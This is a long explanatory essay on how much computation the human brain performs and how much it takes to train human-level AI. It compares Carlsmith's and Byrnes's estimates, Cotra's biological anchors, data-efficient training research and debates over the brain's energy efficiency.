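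For the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, Carlsmith used a network called EfficientNet-B2. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and takes about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the network would use about 10^10 FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires estimates of what share of the brain does the same job and how much more computation it would take to do the job as well as a person. Carlsmith calls his values for both "very made-up".

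His middle case assumes that 1 percent of the visual cortex performs the network's task and that matching people would take 100 times the network's computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so 1 percent of it is 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. Dividing 10^12 FLOP/s by that share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. More extreme assumptions widen the range to between 10^13 and about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

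Those limits nearly coincide with the mechanistic range, but the agreement is only weak evidence, because the values are made up and different ones would give a different answer. The calculation does show that to put the brain well above 10^17 FLOP/s, one must go as far as assuming that the network does less than a thousandth of the computation needed to match about 1 percent of the primary visual cortex, the region where visual signals first reach the cortex.

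### What 20 watts allows

The limit method asks how much computation physics would allow on the brain's energy supply. It relies on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasing means resetting a memory cell so that nobody can recover what it held before. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to

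1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

With 20 joules a second to spend, the brain can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

(A published figure of 1.6 × 10^22, from Anders Sandberg, assumes less than half as much energy per bit.)

Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. If a chip adds 2 and 5 and keeps only the 7, the inputs can't be recovered, because 3 and 4 would give the same result. If each FLOP erased a single bit, a perfectly efficient computer running on 20 watts could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gets about 10^21 for 8-bit arithmetic, and about 10^19 for circuits that multiply the way today's chips do, which erase hundreds of bits per operation.

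Landauer's principle restricts only erasures, so this limit is not a hard ceiling on the brain's computation. In theory, a machine can carry out arbitrarily complicated computations with very few erasures, for instance by keeping its intermediate results and later running the steps backwards to clear them. A brain that worked like this could do more computation than the number of erasures suggests. Carlsmith still thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than the limit method allows. He relies partly on experts who were confident about this, though not all were, and partly on the lower estimates from other methods.

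The brain also seems to operate very far from Landauer's limit. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate that synapses and cells use between 10^5 and 10^8 times the physical minimum. One reason, according to Byrnes, is that a neuron spends energy along the whole length of a fibre to send a spike, even though this only moves a bit from one place to another, which needn't erase anything.

In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) estimate that computation in the cortex uses only about 0.1 watts and communication about 3.5. They count a neuron's combining of incoming signals as computation, and its sending of spikes and release of chemicals at synapses as communication. The rest of the brain's 20 watts goes to other regions, to upkeep, and to heat lost in turning glucose into a form that cells can use.

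If only 0.1 watts were available for erasing bits, Landauer's limit would fall to about 3 × 10^19 erasures per second. But a computer doing the brain's work would also have to get information to the right place, so the lower limit doesn't make that work 200 times easier to reproduce. The split between computation and communication also depends on how they are defined. Much of what Carlsmith counts as the arithmetic of a spike reaching a synapse begins with the release of chemicals, which Levy and Calvert count as communication.

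### Comparing the traffic

If the brain spends most of its signalling energy on moving information, it might be better to measure its communication than its arithmetic. The communication method is to estimate how much information the brain moves, then find how many FLOP/s computers that move similar amounts can do. Communication and computing capacity should be related in any well-designed machine, since processors are wasted if data can't reach them.

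AI Impacts, a research group that Carlsmith cites, compared the brain with computers by how many connections in a network each can follow per second. It estimated that the brain follows between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 connections per second. In the small number of computers it examined, each trillion FLOP/s corresponded to about 1.7 billion connections per second. At that ratio, the brain's rate is equivalent to roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

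The weak point is the ratio of arithmetic to communication, which engineers chose in those computers to suit the prices of parts and their customers' programs. The brain evolved under different constraints, and if it does less arithmetic per signal than a supercomputer, this estimate is too high. Carlsmith didn't check AI Impacts' figures and presents the method mainly as something for others to develop.

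### Carlsmith's judgement

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He sees less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. These are personal judgements, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. His training is in philosophy, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

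Carlsmith also warns that none of his methods directly gives the minimum compute needed to match the brain. Paul Christiano, an adviser to the project, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If Christiano is right, the minimum for the full range of human abilities can't be far below what the brain does. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, and a system that only needed to be good at science might avoid the tasks it applies to.

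### A lower estimate

Byrnes starts from the mechanistic method and argues for a lower figure. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better estimate than 10^15, because the higher figure comes from assuming every neuron has as many synapses as the large ones in the cortex. He prefers a firing rate near the bottom of the range and sees no need for more than one FLOP per spike. These choices give 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

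He would then divide by perhaps another 100, because programmers who understood how the brain learns could write the method directly for a computer chip without imitating neurons. He admits he doesn't justify the size of this factor. He leaves it out of his headline figure of 10^14 FLOP/s, so he considers that figure a very conservative ceiling. He also sets a high standard, a system that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann after people had spent about three years making it more efficient.

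His estimate of memory is more surprising. He suggests that an adult brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or roughly 10 gigabytes, in its 100 trillion synapses. That is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He reasons as follows:

1. About a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge that a language model also has, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts about celebrities and insects.
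2. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would probably fit into 100 gigabytes after compression.
3. GPT-3 holds perhaps 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person, so a person's share would fit into 1 gigabyte.
4. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the total is 10 gigabytes.

As a check, he notes that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which seems to him, if anything, too much.

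One reader objected that the argument is circular because it treats GPT-3's knowledge as sufficient for human-level language, when the hardest part of the question is how much storage such language requires. Byrnes thinks people outperform language models for reasons other than stored knowledge, especially how they work out things they don't already know. That is possible, but it means the 10-gigabyte figure depends on a theory of intelligence as well as a measurement of storage.

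In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections, the first about people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which Byrnes thinks would take about 3 gigabytes even with good compression, and possibly much more. Byrnes is now more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes.

His second correction is that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to track a vast number of unlikely ideas about the world, almost all of them useless at any given moment, in case evidence builds up for one. This would also explain why developers often get better results by training a large network and then shrinking it than by training a small one from the start. Spare synapses may therefore be useful even if they hold no knowledge. Byrnes guesses that the brain needs the spare capacity less than 1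 percent of the time, so a computer could usually work from a much smaller store.

He says that neither correction much changes his view that a gaming PC from January 2023 would probably be enough. The first correction seems to matter more than he allows. His example was a PC with NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory that can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second. It could hold 10 gigabytes of knowledge and read all of it 100 times a second, but if the true amount of knowledge is near 100 gigabytes, it would not fit on the card.

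Another reader pointed out that graphics chips reach their advertised speed only when they multiply large, full grids of numbers. In the brain, most neurons are silent at any moment, and most possible connections don't exist. A chip that handled the brain's network as a full grid would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. The reader estimated that it would take about 10^17 FLOP/s to match the brain's 10^14 spikes at synapses per second. The chip would also have to fetch about one byte from memory for each useful operation, or 10^14 bytes a second, which would take the memory bandwidth of about 100 RTX 4090s.

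This objection is strong against copying the brain's network onto a graphics chip, but Byrnes has in mind a program that does the same job in a form that suits the chip. To show that the brain isn't unusually efficient, he compares it with GPT-3. If the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it deals with language and ideas, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, then the thought takes about 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He puts one step of running and adjusting GPT-3 at about a tenth of that. The usual rule of six FLOP per parameter gives about 10^12, which is closer to a third, and it is far from clear that one step of GPT-3 accomplishes as much as one human thought. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the brain accomplishes vastly more per operation than a chip does.

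### The estimates beside today's chips

The table compares these estimates with the two example chips from earlier. It shows how many whole chips would supply each amount of speed or memory, assuming the chips run at their peak 16-bit speed.

| Estimate | Amount | H100 data-centre chips (10^15 FLOP/s, 80 GB) | RTX 5090 gaming cards (2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, 32 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | | | |
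| Byrnes's ceiling | 10^14 FLOP/s | 1 | 1 |
| Carlsmith's central judgement | 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 | 5 |
| Mechanistic method | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 1 to 100 | 1 to 500 |
| Functional method, visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 1 to 300 | 1 to 1,500 |
| Communication method (AI Impacts) | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 10 to 300 | 50 to 1,500 |
| One seven-layer network per neuron | 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 2 million | 10 million |
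| Limit method, one bit erased per FLOP | 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 7 million | 35 million |
| **Memory** | | | |
| Byrnes's first estimate | 10 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Byrnes's corrected limit | 100 GB | 2 | 4 |
| One byte for each of 10^14 synapses | 100,000 GB | 1,250 | 3,125 |

The speed and memory figures in the table can imply very different amounts of hardware for the same brain. Five gaming cards would supply the speed in Carlsmith's central judgement, but if a computer had to store every synapse separately, it would need more than 3,000 cards.

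## How much compute does it take to learn what a human knows?

A computer fast enough to run a human-level mind would still need the software for one. AI developers produce their software by training it, and people have to learn too. A newborn can't talk or add, but may be an engineer thirty years later. The computation the brain did in those years was enough to learn what the engineer knows, and one can estimate the amount by multiplying the brain's speed by thirty years.

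Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, allows about a billion seconds, or 32 years, for an intelligent person to get from birth to their most productive age. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an enormous effect on the economy.) If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, the total is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

This is the lifetime anchor. Stopping the clock at age 20 would lower it by only a third or so. Learning adds nothing further, because Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's speed already allow for it. The uncertainty about that speed matters far more:

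| Brain's speed | Computation in 32 years | Time on one RTX 5090 at peak speed | Lifetimes in Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | 18 months | 50,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 150 years | 500 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | 15,000 years | 5 |

On the middle estimate, a thousand H100s running at peak speed could do a human lifetime's computation in 12 days. A single gaming card would take impractically long unless the lowest estimate is right.

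Cotra did not expect 10^24 FLOP to be enough with the methods of 2020. Even assuming the lifetime anchor was the right guide, she put the middle of her range about a thousand times higher. Existing systems needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft, had played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. She also cited a brief comparison of human technology with its natural counterparts, which found that the human versions typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture.

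Her other main doubt was commercial. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, so if a little more compute could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have bought that compute. This is a good reason to think nobody in 2020 knew how to build it that way, but it is weak evidence about the minimum compute needed.

### The cost of designing a brain

The lifetime anchor leaves out how the brain evolved to learn well. Cotra calculated two much larger anchors that include the search for the brain's design.

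For the evolution anchor, she estimated the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Most animals in that time were tiny, so she took a small worm as typical. She assumed that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment and that each performed 10^4 FLOP/s:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

The genome anchor starts from the size of the design that evolution found. Human DNA has about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters. Each pair can take four values, which is two bits, so the whole sequence fits in about 750 megabytes. Cotra supposed that researchers could search for a design with one parameter for each of those 750 million bytes. The formula is

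training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per trial × number of trials.

She used 10^16 FLOP/s because she expected human-designed systems to be about ten times less efficient than the brain. Each trial has to run long enough to show whether a change to the design helped. If the goal is a mind that learns well over years, a trial may take years, and she assumed an average of five. The number of trials grows with the number of parameters. Her median result, about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, corresponds to about two billion trials.

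| Anchor | What it includes | FLOP | In lifetimes of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^24 | 1 |
| Genome | A search for a design as small as the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 billion |
| Evolution | Every nervous system for 600 million years | 10^41 | 10^17 |

The figures span seventeen orders of magnitude because the lifetime anchor covers one learner, while the genome and evolution anchors cover a search for a good way to learn. The search takes less compute in the genome anchor than in the evolution anchor because researchers test one design at a time and adjust it deliberately, instead of simulating a population of 10^21 worms.

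Both search figures are very rough. Cotra expected that engineers could improve on evolution fairly easily, for example by using smaller populations and less noisy tests of which designs were better. But she thought she might have left things out, such as the compute needed to simulate DNA in animals with hardly any neurons. She gave a 10 percent chance that 2020 methods would need more than 10^41 FLOP. She based her overall forecast mostly on three other estimates, which were for training a brain-sized neural network with those methods and had medians from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

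### Does anyone have to pay for evolution again?

The main objection to the lifetime anchor is that a newborn's brain already has some knowledge built in. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with a rough idea of what faces look like, how objects behave and how languages are structured. If so, part of the learning happened during evolution, and the 10^24 FLOP estimate covers only the learning after birth.

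The size of the genome limits how much of a person's knowledge can come from evolution. The genome holds 750 megabytes, about a thousandth of the 810 gigabytes that Llama 3.1-405B's parameters take up, and it has to describe the rest of the body as well as the brain. Even if all of it described the brain, it would provide one bit for every 17,000 synapses. It can therefore set general rules for how the brain grows and learns, and perhaps some useful starting assumptions, but it can't contain most of what an adult knows. The mouse genome is about the same size as ours, so humans didn't need a longer genome to become better at science than mice.

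But a small design can be hard to find. A twelve-digit code takes five bytes, yet someone who doesn't know it may need a trillion guesses. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly find a design as compact as the genome. Each parameter in such a design would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks, and she thought researchers would already be using such designs if they were easy to make. She also tested the idea with a calculation for a mouse. If a genome-sized search were enough, a system that learned new video games within an hour should have cost about $2 million to train, but nobody had one in 2020.

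In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes accepts that human intelligence depends on some finely tuned design, such as how the brain's networks are laid out and how quickly they learn. But he is more optimistic about finding that design, and thinks a small team of programmers might get the details right by trial and error. If it took a larger team, the lifetime anchor would not change much, because the compute needed to discover a design is separate from the compute needed to train it. A baby inherits the results of evolution in its genome and doesn't have to repeat the search. The evolution and genome anchors are therefore estimates of discovery compute, and only the lifetime anchor is an estimate of training compute.

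This argument would make the minimum training compute for every ability close to zero if a "method" could contain anything, including a finished model. The lifetime anchor avoids this problem because the genome is small. The brain's example suggests that about 10^24 FLOP of learning is enough for a system that starts with at most 750 megabytes of design, plus whatever information the cell supplies when it reads the genome. Putting that design into a computer could still take extra compute. Cotra mentions that a model might first have to learn what a baby already has, but that would take compute on the scale of training, far less than 10^41 FLOP.

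### Training runs measured in lifetimes

By the middle estimate, GPT-4's training used about 21 human lifetimes of computation and Grok 4's used about 500. Grok 4's training would have used less than one lifetime only if the brain did more than 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's main range, though some of the less likely estimates are much higher.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, uses the same comparison to argue that human learning is about 100,000 times as efficient as AI training. This assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, a figure extrapolated from earlier GPT models. That is 200 times the largest published estimate for any model, and using that estimate instead gives a better-supported factor of 500. Forethought also notes that the calculation assumes an operation in the model is as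 useful as one in the brain, which may not be true.

Today's models learn many more facts than any person does, so the 500-fold difference in compute isn't necessarily all waste. If a newer model knew 100 times as many facts as one person, which was Byrnes's guess for GPT-3, and the compute needed for learning grew in proportion, the model would have used only five times as much compute per person's worth of knowledge. Nobody knows whether compute grows that way. It may grow more slowly, since a person can learn the facts in another encyclopedia without repeating everything they learned in childhood.

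But all this extra knowledge hasn't made models better than people at everything. GPT-6 Astra can break into a web browser, yet it fell short of the level OpenAI set for AI research. If human-level ability needs only 10^24 FLOP of learning, developers already have more than enough compute but lack a method. The comparison is much weaker evidence if the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, because five lifetimes is a small margin for a system that has to learn about insects, tax law and every major programming language.

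The ratio of training compute to running compute also looks very different in people and models. Training Llama 3.1-405B took as much compute as the model would use to write for about 150,000 years at ten tokens a second, while training a brain takes as much as running it for 32 years. Byrnes, extrapolating from language models, puts the difference in this ratio at about seven orders of magnitude and says he has no great explanation for it. Part of the explanation must be that models learn from much more text than people do.

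### How many words does a person need?

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, or at most roughly 30 to 40 million by age three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) puts most children at no more than 100 million words by age 12. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million words for the average college-aged person.

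FineWeb, a public training set of cleaned web pages, contains 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). That is about 50,000 times as much language as the college student has encountered. (Tokens are a little shorter than words, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.) *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts the 9 trillion tokens used to train one small Llama model into about 821,250 years of childhood, at 30,000 words a day.

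Word counts exaggerate the gap somewhat, because children also see, touch and ask about the things people around them discuss, while a language model gets only text. But children also seem to learn differently. Frank studied parents' reports of the words used by 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age raised to some power. If every hour of listening counted equally, the power would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. Frank estimated powers of 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by at least 1,500.

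Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of recorded English speech to children. The power stayed close to 1 for these models. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but an older child can pick up "ibex" in one trip to the zoo. Frank suggests that children speed up because their brains mature and because they use the language they already know to work out new words. His data on children come from parents' questionnaires and can't show which explanation is right.

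Another possible reason is that the brain does far more computation per word. By age 20, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s has done about 2 × 10^15 FLOP for every word the person has encountered. Training Llama 3.1-405B took about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token, roughly a thousandth as much. Most of the brain's computation is for things other than language, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, extra computation might make up for a shortage of text, and researchers have been testing this.

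### Training on less text

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to either 10 million or 100 million words. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), models may go through the text ten times, and the rules don't limit FLOP. The organisers, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, say in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text as children.

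*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best entrants and similar models on tests of grammar. The most common test has 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model gets a pair right when it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent. The best model scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million, while people score close to 90. Models did much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists cite as evidence for inborn grammar, and they hardly beat guessing on questions formed by moving words around.

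Children reach roughly adult grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, without the repeated passes that the models make over their training text. That fits the idea that evolution supplies some of the grammar, but Bazin and colleagues say the results neither prove nor refute it. The models also used much less compute than a child's brain. Training a 100-million-parameter network on ten passes over 100 million words takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. On the middle estimate, a five-year-old's brain has done over 200,000 times as much computation.

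Repeating the text doesn't help for long. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes were almost as good as new text, after which the benefit shrank quickly. Eventually a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for ways to avoid this using 200 million tokens of web text. They strengthened weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters towards zero, to 30 times its usual level in their largest models. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that with unlimited compute, this combination would need 5.17 times less text than the standard method to perform equally well.

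That figure comes from extending a trend to infinitely many, infinitely large models, so nobody has trained a model that achieves it. Kim and colleagues measured a larger saving in a separate experiment, in which they trained an existing model further on mathematical text. Their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion, and they estimated a 17.5-fold saving in data. The model had already learned from a great deal of other text, though, so this saving applies to further training in one subject rather than learning from scratch.

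Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added random gaps to the training text so that models couldn't rely on memorising exact passages. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. They also found that much of a reported advantage for diffusion models, which learn by filling in hidden words, disappeared once the ordinary models in the comparison had strong weight decay too. Claims of large savings therefore depend a lot on how well the researchers tuned the method they compared against.

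In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) achieved the largest data saving from training on a small text collection alone. They trained networks of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens from FineWeb. As each network trained, they repeatedly saved a copy and pushed the network towards a different solution, using the previous copy as a teacher. They then combined the copies' predictions, giving more weight to the more useful copies. After 960 passes through the text in total, the combination predicted new text as well as a reference method would with about 12.9 times as much data. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, the saving averaged 16-fold.

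If a 12.9-fold saving also worked at full scale, a developer could replace FineWeb's 18.5 trillion tokens with 1.4 trillion. That would still be about 4,000 times as much text as the college student has encountered. The saving would close a little under a quarter of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. It is uncertain whether it would hold at that scale, though Kim and colleagues' trends suggest that their own savings would last as the amount of text grows. The models in *q0* are also still weak, and the best combination answered only 49 percent of a set of easy school science questions correctly.

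These methods also seem to benefit less and less from more computation. Mandal and colleagues had already reached a roughly 12-fold saving after 256 passes, and nearly quadrupling the number of passes increased that saving by less than a tenth. The full run took about 10^21 FLOP, or 10^13 for each token of text. That is far below the brain's figure per word, but using 200 times more compute in the same way probably wouldn't produce a child's ability to learn.

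None of this reduces the compute needed for training. Going through 100 million tokens 960 times takes about 74 times as much compute as going once through the 1.29 billion tokens it replaces, if the network is the same size. Anyone can download FineWeb, so a person training a model at home will run out of compute long before they run out of text. Some of the extra compute needed to run a group of networks can be avoided. Kim and colleagues trained a single network to imitate a group of eight and kept 83 percent of the group's advantage, but they had to train all eight first.

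## What does the brain prove about cheap AI?

The brain is the usual evidence that AI could one day be cheap. In *But won’t we run out of data*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that humans run on 100 watts. They take this as proof that nothing fundamental stops a general intelligence from running on the power of a large light bulb. (Their figure is for the whole body, and the brain's share is about 20 watts.)

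They are right about intelligence in general, since people are an example of it. Getting from there to a cheap computer takes an argument with four premises:

1. Human brains do skilled intellectual work on a small budget.
2. A computer could carry out whatever it is that brains do to produce this work.
3. It could do so at a cost comparable to the brain's.
4. People, or AI systems, could find the method.

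If the first three premises are true, the minimum compute for human-level ability is at most about the brain's compute. This bound doesn't depend on the fourth premise, because the minimum is taken over all possible methods, including ones nobody knows. But if the fourth premise is false, nobody will ever build the machine.

### Bodies, culture and computation

The existence of human engineers seems to support the first premise, but it is unclear how much of their ability comes from their brains alone. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that human understanding depends on having a body and growing up among other people. People born blind, deaf, or without limbs can do intellectual work, so no single sense or kind of movement is necessary, though no child has lacked all of them. If a machine needed a body to learn, engineers could give it a robot body or a simulated world. Simulating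 a world would take compute that estimates of the brain's computation leave out.

An engineer also inherits the work of earlier generations. Roughly 100 billion people have been born. If each had done a full lifetime's computation of 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 10^35 FLOP, which is too high because many died young. A machine that had to reinvent human culture from nothing might need compute on that scale. People learn their culture from others, and a machine can read the same books, though it would miss whatever people pass on only by showing each other. The brain's lifetime compute is therefore enough only for a learner with access to a culture.

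The second premise would fail if the brain did something no computer can do. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that mathematicians grasp truths no computation could reach, and that quantum effects in the brain make this possible. Few neuroscientists agree, partly because such effects should vanish in warm tissue far too quickly for a neuron to use them. The philosopher John Searle objected that a simulation of thinking isn't thinking, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. His objection may matter for whether a machine is conscious, but it doesn't matter here, because a proof or computer virus produced by a simulation works as well as any other.

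A more modest doubt is that nobody knows how much the brain computes, so the amount might be beyond any computer. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Carlsmith's report, discussed this with the physicist Jared Kaplan. According to its notes, he thinks limits from Landauer's principle are a helpful answer to people who say "we really just don't know". He also suggests how loose these limits are by comparing them to using the world's population as an upper limit on fraudulent votes in an American election.

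### Power and computation

The third premise is about the resources needed, and it's easy to confuse energy with compute. The brain shows that neurons can do the work on 20 watts, but silicon chips might not be able to, because a chip may use more energy per operation. The estimates of FLOP/s apply more directly to chips, since they describe what a computer would have to do.

On Carlsmith's central judgement, the brain does the equivalent of

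10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 20 watts = 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at peak speed it does about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The result of the comparison depends on the estimate of the brain's speed:

| Brain's speed | Brain's FLOP per joule | Compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^11 | The chip is about 3 times as efficient |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 | The brain is about 35 times as efficient |
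| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 | The brain is about 3,500 times as efficient |

Yudkowsky and Soares put the improvement in AI hardware at 40 percent a year. At that rate, chips would take between ten and eleven years to close a 35-fold gap.

Even a machine that used far more power than the brain would be cheap to run. Suppose it drew 1,000 times the brain's power, or 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, well below the American federal minimum wage of $7.25. At 10,000 times the brain's power, the electricity would cost $20 an hour, still less than many skilled workers earn.

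Electricity is also a small part of the total cost. An H100 running at full power for a year uses about $600 of electricity, while the chip itself costs tens of thousands of dollars. The total therefore depends much more on the number of chips than on the power they draw, and the number of chips needed depends on memory as well as arithmetic.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, has estimated what memory would cost in energy and chips for a network the size of a brain. In the brain, a synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it, so the strengths never have to travel. A graphics chip keeps its parameters in separate memory and has to fetch them. Cannell assumes 10^15 bits of parameters, each travelling about 3 centimetres (3 × 10^7 nanometres) at 10^-19 joules per nanometre. One pass through the network then costs

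10^15 × 10^-19 × 3 × 10^7 = 3,000 joules.

At 100 passes a second, that is 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the brain's power. The chips could use less energy per copy of the system by fetching each parameter once and using it for many copies. Cannell estimates that about 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies at roughly 1 kilowatt each. But someone who wanted only one copy would still need about 1,000 GPUs, because one copy's parameters would fill their memory.

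The human-level AI Cannell describes would be cheap per worker but far too big for a home. Byrnes, who thinks a person's knowledge fits in 10 to 100 gigabytes, expects a single gaming card to be enough. They disagree mostly about whether a machine has to store something for every synapse, which measuring the brain's power can't settle.

### How close is the brain to the limit?

Even if the brain sets an upper limit on the minimum compute needed, the minimum could be far lower. Cannell argues that it isn't. According to the post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he claims that the brain is near the Pareto frontier for practical 10-watt computers, where improving one quality, such as speed, means sacrificing another, such as small size or low power.

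His argument about energy goes roughly like this:

1. A switch has to be reliable. Heat flips it by accident with a probability of about e^(−E/kT), where E is the switch's energy. At Landauer's limit, about 0.02 electronvolts (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules), the switch is wrong about half the time. Cannell allows about 1 electronvolt for reliable computing.
2. A synapse does something like multiplication, and represents numbers by how many charged particles cross a membrane. Random variation in such a count shrinks only with the square root of the number of particles. Precision of one part in 256, or 8 bits, therefore takes about 256 × 256 ≈ 65,000 particles, which Cannell puts at about 6,000 electronvolts per multiplication. At 10^15 multiplications a second, this comes to about 1 watt.
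3. Sending a bit along a wire costs about 10^-19 joules for every nanometre. The brain has roughly 10^18 nanometres of fibres, and at 10 bits a second this also comes to about 1 watt.

The total is about 2 watts. If Cannell is right, engineers could cut the brain's power use by a factor of about ten by doing the same computation in better materials, rather than by the factor of a million that Yudkowsky had claimed.

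DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that none of the three steps follows from the laws of physics. A reliable switch has to hold a lot of energy, but a machine can recover most of it when it erases the bit. A computer doesn't have to multiply by counting particles, and a digital 8-bit multiplication could in theory use less than 0.32 electronvolts, almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

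Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit they erase. He said that almost nobody is trying to build computers that avoid this loss, and that such computers may never be practical at room temperature. He agreed that he should have been more careful to say "limits for conventional computation".

The contest also produced an objection to the third step, based on an ordinary cable. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a calculation for 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable. For every watt of signal that enters the cable, 0.906 watts is lost as heat, and the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is therefore about 6 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times less than the 10^-14 that Cannell treated as a lower bound. This refutes the bound as a law of nature, but it is less of a problem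 for the practical claim, because the cable is more than two centimetres thick and a chip needs billions of connections.

Byrnes was one of the four winners. Cannell had pictured a wire as a row of tiny cells that each copy the bit to the next. Byrnes rejected this picture because the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere almost at once, without any copying. The organiser, who described himself as a layman, had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view but ended up much more sceptical of it. He still thought many of Cannell's points about hardware trade-offs were sensible.

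Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed also differed on the brain's efficiency. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentions biological systems that may use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says the brain uses so much energy that we should presume evolution has highly optimised it. Both could be right if evolution has done about as well as it can with cells that have to grow, feed and repair themselves.

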